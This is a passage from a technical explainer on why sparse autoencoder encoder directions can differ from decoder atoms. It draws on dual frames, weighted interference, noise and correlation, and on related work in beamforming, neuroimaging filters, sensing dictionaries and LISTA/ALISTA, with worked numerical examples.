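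### How much of the error is scale?

Rescaling matters again when the measure is squared error. Shi and colleagues consider uncorrelated features with equal variance and no noise. With the variance set to 1, reading a tight frame with its own atoms gives a total squared error of p(p − m)/m. The best untied readouts reduce this by a factor of p/m, to p − m. With eight atoms per dimension, untying the weights seems to cut the error to an eighth.

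For one readout w, the expected squared error is

(1 − wᵀdᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵀdⱼ)² = wᵀSw − 2wᵀdᵢ + 1

Without a unit-response condition, the error is smallest at w = S⁻¹dᵢ, the canonical dual vector without rescaling, where it equals 1 − ℓᵢ. Summed over the atoms, this gives p − m for any dictionary that spans the space. For a tight frame, S⁻¹dᵢ = (m/p)dᵢ, so the best readout points along the atom but is shorter by a factor of p/m, and the whole gain comes from scale rather than direction. An SAE with tied directions and an adjustable length for each readout could have the same gain.

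If the frame is not tight, changing the readout's direction can also reduce the error. Scaling each atom to minimise its own error leaves an error of 1 − Cᵢ, where Cᵢ is the feature capacity. The three-atom dictionary shows how the effects of scaling and direction compare.

| Readouts | Responses to own atoms | Total squared cross-talk | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
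| Rescaled duals | 1, 1, 1 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Atoms, each scaled to minimise error | 0.61, 0.50, 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.15 |
| Canonical duals | 0.68, 0.50, 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Reading out features with the canonical duals instead of the atoms halves the error. Shortening the atoms accounts for 85% of that improvement, and changing their direction accounts for the other 15%.

The shorter readouts have less error because they scale down everything they report, including interference. In a tight frame with eight atoms per dimension, the best readouts report each feature at an eighth of its size and explain an eighth of its variance. Full-length atoms give an error of 7p, which is worse than the error of p from reporting zero for every feature. So the factor of p/m mostly measures how badly full-length readouts do when all the features vary at once, and it isn't evidence that an encoder should point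 in a different direction from its decoder.

### Sparse inputs in the worst case

Suppose the code is sparse, with at most k nonzero coefficients, each between −1 and 1, and we want every reading to be within ε of the true value. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies how many dimensions this takes if one fixed set of linear readouts must work for every such input.

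Reading each feature with its own atom gives an upper bound on the interference that remains after the best linear readout. If all overlaps between atoms are below ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε of cross-talk to any reading. For a fixed ε, random atoms for p features have overlaps this small once the number of dimensions reaches a constant times k² log p. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number of active features requires about four times as many dimensions.

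Separate readouts can't do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readouts need at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(p/k) dimensions, provided p is large enough compared with k. Their proof starts from the matrix M, whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Alon proved that if such a matrix has low rank, some off-diagonal entry must be large. They apply this to every group of p/(4k + 1) features and show that if m is too small, each group contains a pair with cross-talk above ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that one readout has cross-talk this large with at least 2k other atoms. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so turning on k of those features together causes an error of more than ε in the reading.

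Methods that search for a sparse code separately for each input need only about k log(p/k) dimensions. The k² scaling therefore comes from using a fixed linear readout, and untying the weights doesn't avoid it.

Garg and colleagues also show that a readout can work well even when it is nearly orthogonal to its atom. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c₁, …, cₚ, a and b. Let the atoms be cᵢ + a, before scaling to length one, and let the readouts be cᵢ + b. Each readout gives nearly 1 on its own atom and nearly 0 on every other atom, but the cosine between readout and atom is only about 0.5. Using larger multiples of a and b brings the cosine closer to 0.

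Only part of this gap is useful. Leaving a out of the readouts avoids the direction that all the atoms share, but adding b has no benefit. The readouts cᵢ, which omit b, work just as well and pick up half as much noise variance, and their cosine with their atoms is 0.71. A readout can therefore be nearly perfect at a cosine of 0.5, Nanda's median, even when some of its tilt has nothing to do with interference. Garg and colleagues show that the readout can't tilt this far if both vectors must have length close to 1, because a response near 1 then means they point in nearly the same direction.

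### Sparse inputs in the typical case

The worst case needs k features whose cross-talk all has the same sign. If the active features have nothing to do with how the atoms happen to overlap, positive and negative cross-talk partly cancel, and the sum grows roughly with √k instead of k. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to get a bound that is linear in k. For random unit atoms, a fixed support of k features and no noise, reading with the atoms keeps every error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

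m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2p/δ)

With a million features, ten active at once, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's result gives about 1,500 dimensions. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for their upper bound gives about 26,000 with the same numbers. Both figures are sufficient rather than necessary. The larger one covers every support at once, with a 1% chance that the random dictionary is unsuitable. Vompa's covers any one support chosen without looking at the atoms, so some supports may still fail badly in a given dictionary.

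A trained dictionary isn't random, which limits how directly the result applies to SAEs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues get a similar result for a given dictionary by making the support, the set of active features, random instead. They assume that features are either on or off, use the atoms as readout directions, add a bias and apply a ReLU. For a tight frame with small enough overlaps, this finds exactly the active features with high probability when their expected number is well below m/log p. Guarantees that hold for every support cover only up to about √m active features.

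### Why the readout needs a threshold

A bias followed by a ReLU acts as a threshold, which can separate active from inactive features despite interference. In one of Ivanitskiy and colleagues' examples, 50 atoms form a tight frame in 25 dimensions, and every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. Since the frame is tight, the atoms are already the best linear readouts. With three features on, an active feature reads at least 5/7 and an inactive one at most 3/7, so a threshold between those values always separates them. With four features on, both bounds are 4/7, so a threshold is no longer guaranteed to work.

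Their example has six features on, twice as many as the guarantee allows, and a threshold of 6/7 still separates them from the other 44. Without the threshold, nearly all of the false readings on those 44 features would be harmless individually, but they add up. If the signs of the overlaps are random, the squares of the false readings sum to about 5.4, compared with 6 for the squares of the true values. In a tight frame with eight atoms per dimension, the sum for the false readings would be about seven times the sum for the true values. The floor prevents any linear readout from removing the false readings, but a threshold can set them all to zero.

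Adding a threshold doesn't remove the limit on worst-case inputs. Garg and colleagues extend their lower bound to on-off features and conclude that a bias and an activation function do not significantly increase the number of features a layer can store. Uneven leverage makes the limit stricter. In the dictionaries that Borobia and colleagues measured, at least one feature has such low leverage that no linear readout with a threshold can detect it correctly on every input once the number of active features reaches a value between 13 and 45, depending on the dictionary. Random dictionaries of the same shapes reach that point with 4 to 40 more active features.

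The threshold also leaves the cross-talk between active features in place. In the example with six features on, each active reading is 1 plus five overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7, which can't add up to zero. Ivanitskiy and colleagues subtract the threshold and multiply by 7/3 to bring the readings back towards 1, but the closest possible readings are 0.67 and 1.33, so the SAE would identify all six features correctly but get all their strengths wrong.

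## How do firing rates, noise and correlation change the best readout?

The frame operator counts every atom once, so the rescaled dual gives equal weight to cross-talk from a feature that fires on one token in ten and from one that fires on one in a million. Cross-talk only causes an error when the other feature is on, so the best readout depends on how often and how strongly the features fire, how much noise there is, and which features fire together.

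### Unequal firing rates

Let qⱼ = E[zⱼ²] be the mean squared code of feature j, where E is the average over inputs. A feature that is on 20% of the time at strength 1 has a mean square of 0.2, and so does a feature that is on 5% of the time at strength 2. Using these numbers as weights, we now want the vector w that minimises

Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼ(wᵀdⱼ)²  subject to  wᵀdᵢ = 1

The derivation for equal weights carries over if we replace S with the weighted frame operator

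R = q₁d₁d₁ᵀ + q₂d₂d₂ᵀ + … + qₚdₚdₚᵀ

and the best readout is R⁻¹dᵢ divided by dᵢᵀR⁻¹dᵢ. Feature i's own weight has no effect on the answer, because unit response fixes its term in the sum at qᵢ.

Take the dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) again, and suppose that q₂ = 0.2 and q₃ = 0.02. A readout (1, t) for atom 1 has a weighted interference of

0.2(0.8 + 0.6t)² + 0.02t²

which is smallest at t ≈ −1.04. With equal weights the best readout was (1, −0.35), at a cosine of 0.94 with the atom. Now it is (1, −1.04), and the cosine is 0.69. The response to atom 2 falls from 0.59 to 0.17, while the response to atom 3 grows from −0.35 to −1.04. That is a good trade because feature 3 rarely fires. The weighted interference is 0.128 for the atom, 0.072 for the equal-weights readout and 0.028 for the new one.

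Without noise, only the ratio of the two weights matters.

| q₂/q₃ | Best readout for atom 1 | Cosine with the atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, −0.05) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (1, −0.35) | 0.94 |
| 10 | (1, −1.04) | 0.69 |
| 100 | (1, −1.30) | 0.61 |

As the ratio grows, the readout approaches (1, −1.33), which doesn't respond to atom 2 at all.

Unequal firing rates can also tilt the best readouts away from the atoms in a tight frame. An atom is its own best readout when it is an eigenvector of R, and overlaps that balance under equal weights may not balance under unequal ones. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, for example, weights of 0.2 for the second feature and 0.02 for the third tilt the best readout for the first by 25°.

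With equal weights, the eigenvalues of S limit how far a readout can tilt, and in the three-atom dictionary they keep the cosine above 0.943. Unequal weights lowered it to 0.69 without moving any atom, so the eigenvalues are a weaker test than they seemed. Even if the decoder matrix in Nanda's replication were too close to tight for equally weighted interference to explain his median cosine of 0.5, unequal firing rates still might. Checking this requires the mean squared codes, and for a trained SAE the only codes available are its own encoder's estimates.

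The sum of weighted squares equals the average squared cross-talk only if the products zⱼzₖ of different features average to zero. SAE codes are usually nonnegative, so their products average to more than zero even when the features fire independently. A bias can remove the average cross-talk, leaving only its variance. For independent features, the weights should then be the codes' variances instead of their mean squares. The difference is small for rare features. If features 2 and 3 are on-off and fire 20% and 2% of the time, their variances are 0.16 and 0.0196, and the best readout for atom 1 is (1, −0.99), compared with (1, −1.04) using mean squares.

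Costa and Tolooshams also weight overlaps by how features fire, but they define the effective interference between features i and j as (dᵢᵀdⱼ)E[zᵢzⱼ]. This is the overlap, times how often both features are on, times the average product of their strengths when they are. It measures how the two features' contributions combine in the reconstruction, so it is zero for a pair that never fires together. The weights in R also count inputs where feature j is on and feature i is off. The readout has to account for these inputs because cross-talk from feature j can produce a false reading of feature i there.

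### Noise

If the noise has variance σ² in every direction and is independent of the features, it adds σ²‖w‖² to the variance of a reading, so the best readout uses R + σ²I in place of R. Adding σ² to every eigenvalue brings their ratios closer to 1, which moves the readout towards the atom. In the example with weights of 0.2 and 0.02, a noise variance of 0.1 changes the readout for atom 1 from (1, −1.04) to (1, −0.5) and raises its cosine with the atom from 0.69 to 0.89.

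Noise affects the best readout only through its variance relative to the weights. Dividing the two weights and the noise variance by ten leaves the readout at (1, −0.5). If the noise stays the same while every feature fires less often, the best readouts move closer to their atoms. Even a little noise can have this effect, because a feature that is on 2% of the time at strength 1 has a mean square of 0.02, which is about the variance of noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 in each direction.

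In a language model, the noise could include features missing from the dictionary, so there is no reason to expect it to be equally strong in all directions. If the noise has covariance matrix N, the best readout uses R + N. It tilts away from directions where the noise is concentrated, just as it tilts away from crowded atoms.

### Least interference or least error

We can also choose the readout that estimates zᵢ from the activation with the smallest average squared error, instead of the one that minimises interference at unit response. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is no noise, this only makes the readout shorter. Correlation between features can also change its direction.

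Let the guess be wᵀx + b. The best bias b makes the average guess equal to the average of zᵢ. What remains is the variance of wᵀx − zᵢ, which is

wᵀCov(x)w − 2wᵀCov(x, zᵢ) + Var(zᵢ)

Setting the gradient to zero gives Cov(x)w = Cov(x, zᵢ). Let C be the covariance matrix of the codes and eᵢ the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Since x = Dz + ε and the noise is uncorrelated with the codes, Cov(x, zᵢ) = DCeᵢ, and so

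w = Cov(x)⁻¹DCeᵢ, where Cov(x) = DCDᵀ + N

Shi and colleagues write the total error of all the readouts as tr((M − I)C(M − I)ᵀ) + tr(WᵀNW), where M = WᵀD as before. The first term measures the errors in the codes, and the second measures the effect of the noise. Minimising this total one readout at a time gives the formula above.

If the features are uncorrelated, C is diagonal and DCeᵢ is the atom dᵢ multiplied by the variance of zᵢ. The least-error readout is then parallel to Cov(x)⁻¹dᵢ. The least-interference readout has the same direction once a bias has removed the average cross-talk, so the two differ only in length.

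The two-atom dictionary from the beginning, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), shows both. Here the two codes are uncorrelated with variance 1. Without noise, both criteria give (1, −0.75) for feature 1, which has a cosine of 0.8 with the feature's atom. At a noise variance of 1, the least-interference readout is (1, −0.29) and the least-error readout is (0.45, −0.13). Both have a cosine of 0.96 with the atom, but the least-error readout shrinks the feature to less than half its size. As the noise grows, the cosine tends to 1 under either criterion.

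An SAE's loss compares x̂ with x and doesn't include the true codes, so the SAE isn't trained on either criterion. Without the nonlinearity and the sparsity penalty, every dual of the dictionary would give the same loss. The two criteria are still useful as reference points for what a good encoder might look like.

### Correlated features

Now let the same two features have a correlation of 0.5, still with unit variances and a noise variance of 1. For feature 1, DCe₁ = d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (1.3, 0.4), and the covariance matrix of the activations is

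Cov(x) = [2.96, 0.88; 0.88, 1.64]

Solving for w gives (0.436, 0.010), which is only about 1° from the atom. The least-interference readout stays at (1, −0.29) because it depends on the variance of feature 2 and the noise, and neither has changed.

The reason for the difference is that feature 2 is now evidence about feature 1. Subtracting some of atom 2 from the readout removes cross-talk, but it also throws this evidence away. To see how the two effects balance, we can use the identity Cov(x)⁻¹DC = D(DᵀD + σ²C⁻¹)⁻¹. For two features with unit variances, overlap g and correlation ρ, it makes the least-error readout parallel to

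(1 + σ²/(1 − ρ²)) d₁ − (g − σ²ρ/(1 − ρ²)) d₂

The readout points along the atom when g = σ²ρ/(1 − ρ²). With an overlap g of 0.6 and a noise variance σ² of 1, this happens at a correlation ρ of 0.47. Stronger correlation tilts the readout towards the neighbour instead of away from it.

| Correlation | Least-error readout, scaled to start with 1 | Cosine with the atom | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
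| −0.5 | (1, −0.64) | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 0 | (1, −0.29) | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.02) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | (1, 0.38) | 0.94 | 0.28 |

The effect of correlation also depends on the sign of the overlap. If the overlap were −0.6, the cosine at a correlation of 0.5 would be 0.84, the same as in the first row. Correlation therefore reduces the angle between the readout and the atom when it has the same sign as the overlap, until the readout starts tilting the other way, and increases the angle when the signs differ. Without noise, correlation has no effect on this angle in this example, because (1, −0.75) already recovers feature 1 exactly.

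Large negative correlations are rare among sparse features. Two on-off features that each fire 2% of the time and never together have a correlation of only −0.02. Mutual exclusion therefore has almost no effect on the linear readout with the least error. The LessWrong commenter gave it as a case where untied weights could help.

The least-error readout has a drawback for interpretability. At a correlation of 0.5, its response to atom 2 is 0.62 times its response to its own atom, so feature 2 alone produces a large reading for feature 1. That reading is a sensible guess on average, but anyone who takes it to mean feature 1 is present will often be wrong. The least-interference readout cuts the ratio to 0.37, and with the best scale and bias, its squared error is only slightly higher, at 0.46 instead of 0.43.

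Costa and Tolooshams have some evidence on whether trained encoders resemble the least-error or the least-interference readout. They trained untied SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Pairs of features that were often strongly active together tended to have positively overlapping atoms, yet each readout's response to the other atom stayed near zero. With much noise, a least-error readout would let some positive cross-talk through, so the near-zero response looks more like least interference. It would also fit least error with little noise, since the two criteria then agree for such pairs.

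Correlation among the other features matters under both criteria. Suppose that features 2 and 3 in the three-atom dictionary always fire together at the same strength. Their combined contribution is then always a multiple of d₂ + d₃ = (0.8, 1.6). The readout (1, −0.5) for feature 1 responds to atom 2 with 0.5 and to atom 3 with −0.5, so the two errors always cancel. The weighted frame operator does not account for this cancellation because it adds up squared responses one atom at a time. To include the correlation, we replace R with the matrix DCDᵀ, leaving feature i out of the sum.

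The floor of p − m on the total squared error was derived for uncorrelated features, and correlation can bring the error below it. Shi and colleagues point out that correlated codes may vary only within a smaller subspace that the readouts can recover. Here three features vary in only two independent ways, so two dimensions are enough to read all of them without error.

A tied encoder can adjust to features that fire together by changing the length of its readouts. Costa and Tolooshams derive the best length for a readout that must point along its atom, assuming the codes are nearly optimal for the active atoms. The readout should be shorter than the atom if the average cross-talk is positive when the feature is on, and longer if it is negative. For two features with an overlap of 0.6 that always fire together at equal strength, using the atom as the readout gives 1.6 times the true value,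 and a length of 1/1.6 = 0.625 corrects this. But the same readout would give only 0.625 if the feature fired alone at strength 1.

### Beamformers

Engineers who use antenna or microphone arrays have the same choice between the atom and a tilted readout. A signal from a given direction reaches the sensors with a particular pattern of delays, written as a direction vector. A beamformer takes a weighted sum of the sensor outputs, so its response to a source is the inner product of the weights and that source's direction vector. Van Veen and Buckley (1988), in *Beamforming*, divide beamformers into data-independent ones, whose weights are fixed in advance, and statistically optimum ones, whose weights depend on the statistics of the received data. Statistically optimum beamformers generally place nulls, directions of zero response, on the interfering sources.

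The conventional beamformer, which TU Berlin's *Beamforming Algorithms* also calls the Bartlett beamformer, uses the direction vector itself as its weights, just as a tied SAE uses the atom. The main alternative comes from Capon's *High-resolution frequency-wavenumber spectrum analysis* (1969). It replaces S with Cov(x) in the formula for the rescaled dual, so its weights are Cov(x)⁻¹dᵢ divided by dᵢᵀCov(x)⁻¹dᵢ. For uncorrelated features, this is the least-interference readout when each feature's interference is weighted by its variance and noise is included.

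When features are correlated, the Capon beamformer gives a different readout from both the least-interference and least-error methods. It minimises the variance of the whole output, including the signal, so it can lower that variance by using one source to cancel part of another. In the two-atom example with a correlation of 0.5 and no noise, it gives (1, −1.375) instead of the perfect readout (1, −0.75). The output is then z₁ − 0.5z₂, which has a variance of 0.75, lower than that of z₁. With a noise variance of 1, it gives (1, −0.54), which has a cosine of 0.88 with the atom. For the same data, the least-interference readout has a cosine of 0.96 and the least-error readout almost 1. This case matters in practice because, as Van Veen and Buckley note, signals reaching an array are often correlated when the same wave arrives by several paths.

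### Filters and patterns in brain recordings

Neuroscientists face the problem from the other side. They often train a linear decoder to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing, and then want to know where in the brain the relevant activity is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against reading this off the decoder's weights. They distinguish patterns, which describe how a signal appears across the measurement channels, from filters, which extract the signal from those channels. A decoder column in an SAE corresponds to a pattern, and an encoder column to a filter. (The terms are awkward here, since a "decoder" of brain activity does the job of an SAE's encoder.)

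In their simplest example, channel 1 records a signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the disturbance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal, so the filter is (1, −1), but the signal's pattern is (1, 0). Interpreting the sizes of the filter weights as signal strengths would lead to the wrong conclusion that the signal is equally strong in both channels. The same arithmetic applies to the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, whose first dual vector is also (1, −1).

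Another of their examples has correlated noise but no second source. Two experimental conditions differ by 3 in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2, and the noise has the covariance matrix [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets twice the weight of channel 1 even though it carries no information about the condition. This filter lies 63° from its pattern. Compared with channel 1 alone, it responds equally to the signal but reduces the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42, which raises the output's correlation with the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. If the rest of the activation is correlated in this way, an SAE readout could be just as far from its atom even when no atoms overlap.

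Haufe and colleagues also give a way to convert filters into patterns. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, which uses the method to find the brain areas behind a speech decoder, writes it as

A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹

where the columns of W are the filters, ŝ = Wᵀx are their outputs and the columns of A are the patterns. In an overcomplete dictionary there are more linear readings than dimensions, so Cov(ŝ) has no inverse. We can still convert one filter at a time. The last factor is then a single number, and the pattern is proportional to Cov(x)w, the form that *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies to a classifier of brain connectivity.

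The least-error readout w satisfies Cov(x)w = DCeᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated, DCeᵢ is a multiple of feature i's atom, however far w tilts from that atom. Multiplying an encoder direction by the covariance of the activations should then recover the decoder direction. This is a stricter check than the cosine between the encoder and decoder directions, because a tilt unrelated to interference or noise would generally remain after the multiplication. The check fails when features are correlated, because DCeᵢ then also contains the atoms of the features that fire together with feature i. In the two-atom example with a correlation of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the readout is within about 1° of the atom, but Cov(x)w = (1.3, 0.4) is 17° away from it.

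## What had sparse coding already found about separate readouts?

Beamformers and brain decoders mostly look for one source at a time, while sparse coding has to find which few of many atoms make up a signal and how strongly each is present. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard in general, so practical algorithms approximate it. Some of these algorithms gave each atom a readout vector separate from the atom itself, years before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

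### Detecting atoms and rebuilding the signal

The simplest algorithm, thresholding, takes the inner product of the signal with every atom, keeps the k atoms with the largest absolute inner products, and finds the weighted sum of those atoms that comes closest to the signal. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) picks one atom at a time. It takes the atom with the largest absolute inner product, fits the signal with all the atoms picked so far, subtracts the fit from the signal, and repeats the search on what is left.

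Both algorithms use the atoms both to detect which ones are present and to rebuild the signal, and overlap between atoms can cause detection errors. For example, if the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and the signal is the sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0), then the inner products are 1, 1 and 4/3. The third atom isn't in the signal, but thresholding with k = 2 keeps it and drops one of the others, and OMP picks it first. The readouts (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 3) each give 1 on their own atom and 0 on the other two. On this signal they give 1, 1 and 0, so thresholding keeps the right two atoms and the fit recovers their strengths.

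*Dictionary Preconditioning for Greedy Algorithms* (Schnass and Vandergheynst, 2008) made this change in general. It splits thresholding and OMP into a sensing step, which uses a second set of vectors called the sensing dictionary, and a reconstruction step, which still uses the atoms. Sensing with the atoms fails when the total overlap between one atom and a group of others is too high. With a sensing dictionary, success depends instead on the cross-talk between the two sets of vectors, which can be considerably lower than the overlap among the atoms. The algorithm's complexity stays the same.

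Each sensing vector must have unit response to its own atom. This puts the scores on one scale so that they can be ranked. Thresholding keeps the k largest scores and then calculates new coefficients, so a sensing dictionary only has to get the ranking right. A TopK SAE also keeps the k largest scores but uses them as the coefficients, so its readouts have to get the strengths right too.

### Using the firing rates

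In *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation*, Ruetz and Schnass (2020) extended sensing dictionaries to atoms that appear at different rates. To show that such differences are common, they broke patches of a photograph into wavelets and found that large wavelets appeared far more often than small ones.

In their model, atom j has its own probability pⱼ of being active, up to an adjustment that keeps the number of active atoms at exactly k, and each coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative. They prove that thresholding finds the whole support with high probability if two quantities are small enough. One is the largest single cross-talk. The other is the largest value, over all readouts i, of

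Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ(wᵢᵀdⱼ)²

This is the weighted interference of the worst readout, with firing probabilities as the weights. Ruetz and Schnass minimise the sum over all readouts instead of the maximum, because the sum has a closed-form solution. Each readout appears in only one term of the sum, so minimising the sum minimises every term, and so the maximum too. Their sensing dictionary therefore consists of the least-interference readouts for unequal firing rates, R⁻¹dᵢ / (dᵢᵀR⁻¹dᵢ), with the probabilities pⱼ as the weights in R. When all the probabilities are equal, the formula gives the rescaled dual, which Ruetz and Schnass credit to Schnass and Vandergheynst's 2007 paper *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*.

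They tested the formula on two dictionaries of 256 atoms in 128 dimensions, one random and one made from cosine waves. For each of three distributions of firing rates and each support size from 1 to 80, they generated 1,000 signals with coefficients of 1 or −1 and counted how often each algorithm found the full support. They compared the original atoms with the equal-rates sensing dictionary and the one built for the actual rates. Using the actual rates improved recovery for both thresholding and OMP, and they call the improvement quite significant.

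The simulations are better evidence than the theorem here. If all atoms fire at equal rates, no readouts for a dictionary of this size can meet the theorem's conditions, even with only one active atom, because the lowest possible interference is too high. The theorem still shows which quantity to minimise.

A third algorithm, basis pursuit, has no separate sensing step. It looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the signal exactly. Ruetz and Schnass instead multiplied the signal and all the atoms by R^−½ and rescaled the atoms to length one, which also improved recovery. The inner product of a transformed atom with the transformed signal is

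(R^−½dᵢ)ᵀ(R^−½x) = dᵢᵀR⁻¹x

up to scale, so reading with the transformed atom gives the same result as reading the original signal with the sensing vector. The gap between an atom and its best readout therefore depends on the coordinates. In the transformed space the weighted frame operator is the identity, and tied weights would be enough.

### ISTA and its learned version

Another approach to sparse coding is to minimise an objective that trades accuracy against sparsity:

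½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ|zᵢ|

This is the Lasso, and λ sets the strength of the ℓ₁ penalty, the sum of absolute values. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with z = 0 and repeats the update

z ← soft(z + (1/L)Dᵀ(x − Dz), λ/L)

where L is the largest eigenvalue of the frame operator. The function soft(·, θ) moves every number towards zero by θ and sets those smaller than θ in size to zero. At each step, ISTA subtracts the signal that the current code would produce, reads the remainder with the atoms, and corrects the code.

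The first step from z = 0 gives soft(Dᵀx/L, λ/L). If the coefficients can't be negative, this is a tied SAE encoder with readouts scaled by 1/L, a bias of −λ/L and a ReLU. Later steps remove some of the cross-talk left by the first, which a one-pass encoder can't do.

ISTA can need hundreds or thousands of steps. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed learned ISTA, or LISTA, which treats a fixed number of steps as the layers of a neural network:

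z ← soft(W₁x + W₂z, θ)

Each layer has its own W₁, W₂ and θ, trained on signals whose true codes are known. According to *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), networks with 10 to 20 layers often match ISTA's accuracy in one or two orders of magnitude fewer steps. The rows of W₁ are readouts, and the design does not tie them to the atoms.

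Chen and colleagues asked what the weights must satisfy if LISTA is to converge to the true code for every sufficiently sparse, noiseless signal. They proved that, as long as W₂ stays bounded, it must approach I − W₁D in the deep layers, while the thresholds must approach zero. Writing W for the transpose of W₁ and applying this relation in every layer gives

z ← soft(z + Wᵀ(x − Dz), θ)

The network has to use the atoms to predict the signal, but it can use other vectors, W, to read the remainder. The remainder is zero at the true code, so every choice of W leaves that code unchanged. In simulations with 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, the network with this constraint was as accurate as ordinary LISTA at the final layer and more accurate at the intermediate layers.

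### The smallest possible worst cross-talk

The choice of W does affect how fast the code converges. To measure this, Chen and colleagues define the generalized mutual coherence of a dictionary:

μ̃(D) = min over W of maxᵢ≠ⱼ |wᵢᵀdⱼ|, subject to wᵢᵀdᵢ = 1 for every i

Suppose each readout must respond with exactly 1 to its own atom. Then μ̃ is the lowest achievable value for the largest response of any readout to another atom. Ordinary mutual coherence is the largest overlap between two atoms, which is the value obtained by using the atoms themselves as readouts, so μ̃ can't exceed it. The paper's second theorem says that if at most k coefficients are nonzero and k < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2, suitable weights and thresholds make the error shrink exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise.

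The noiseless proof is short. Let E be the largest total absolute error that the current layer can have on any allowed signal. An inactive atom's score is then pure cross-talk, at most μ̃E, so a threshold of μ̃E removes every false reading. For an active atom, unit response cancels the old error in its own coefficient. What remains is cross-talk from the errors in the other active coefficients, plus up to μ̃E from the threshold. Adding these over k active atoms gives a new total error of at most

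μ̃(k − 1)E + kμ̃E = μ̃(2k − 1)E

The theorem's condition, μ̃(2k − 1) < 1, makes the error shrink at every layer. The same argument works for any unit-response readouts whose largest cross-talk is below 1/(2k − 1), so the readouts don't have to reach μ̃ exactly.

The guarantee holds only when few atoms are active. For 500 atoms in 250 dimensions, the lower bound on the largest cross-talk makes μ̃ at least 0.045, which limits k to at most 11. LISTA still worked well on Chen and colleagues' simulated codes, which had about 50 nonzero coefficients. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the size of the SAE that Bricken and colleagues analysed, the limit would be 12.

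### Worst cross-talk or total squared cross-talk?

Finding the readouts that reach μ̃ means solving a large linear programme. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, chose W by solving an easier problem:

minimise ‖WᵀD‖² subject to wᵢᵀdᵢ = 1 for every i

where ‖WᵀD‖² is the sum of the squared entries of WᵀD. That sum equals w₁ᵀSw₁ + … + wₚᵀSwₚ, with one term for each readout. The constraints also apply to one readout at a time, so the problem splits into p separate ones. Each is the least-interference problem with equal weights, and its solution is the rescaled dual, S⁻¹dᵢ/ℓᵢ. ALISTA (analytic LISTA) therefore uses the same readouts as the 2007 sensing dictionary.

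All the layers share this matrix, and training sets only a step size and a threshold for each layer. With 16 layers, 500 atoms and 250 dimensions, that means learning 32 numbers instead of about two million. According to the paper's full title, the analytic weights are as good as learned ones. The *ICLR 2019 LISTA Poster* (2019) also reports that the two give comparable recovery errors with noise, including noise at a thousandth of the signal's power. Noise that weak would barely change the best readouts for a random dictionary of this shape.

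In the three-atom dictionary with atoms (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), minimising the sum of squared cross-talk into each readout can give different readouts from minimising the largest single cross-talk into it.

| Atom | Least squared cross-talk | Responses to the other atoms | Least worst cross-talk | Responses to the other atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | (1, −0.35) | 0.59, −0.35 | (1, −0.50) | 0.50, −0.50 |
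| d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80, 0.60 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71, 0.71 |
| d₃ = (0, 1) | (−0.29, 1) | −0.29, 0.37 | (−0.33, 1) | −0.33, 0.33 |

The worst-case readouts tilt until the two responses are equal in size. The generalized mutual coherence is 0.71, while the largest overlap between atoms is 0.8. Atom 2 is its own best readout under the squared criterion, but its worst-case readout is 8° away, so the eigenvector rule applies only to squared cross-talk.

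The better criterion depends on what the readouts are for. A guarantee for every sparse signal has to allow for the worst cross-talk, since some signal will trigger it. Average performance can suffer more from many moderate responses than from one large response to an atom that is rarely active. Ruetz and Schnass give an example where the two kinds of measure lead to different conclusions. They compared two ways of taking 512 measurements from image patches described by 4,096 wavelets, and recovered the patches with basis pursuit.

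| | Largest single overlap | Worst weighted interference (square root) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.89 | 3.80 | 0.18 |
| Variable-density sampling | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

Variable-density sampling had a larger maximum overlap but only a third of the error, which is consistent with the weighted interference. The comparison covers only two measurement schemes, and the measure that squares the overlaps also includes the firing rates, so we can't tell how much the squaring and the firing rates each contribute.

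ALISTA chooses its readout weights by minimizing their squared overlaps with the other atoms, without accounting for how often each atom is active. This is reasonable in the usual simulations, where every atom is active 10% of the time. If atoms were active at different rates, the sensing dictionary of Ruetz and Schnass would be the natural replacement.

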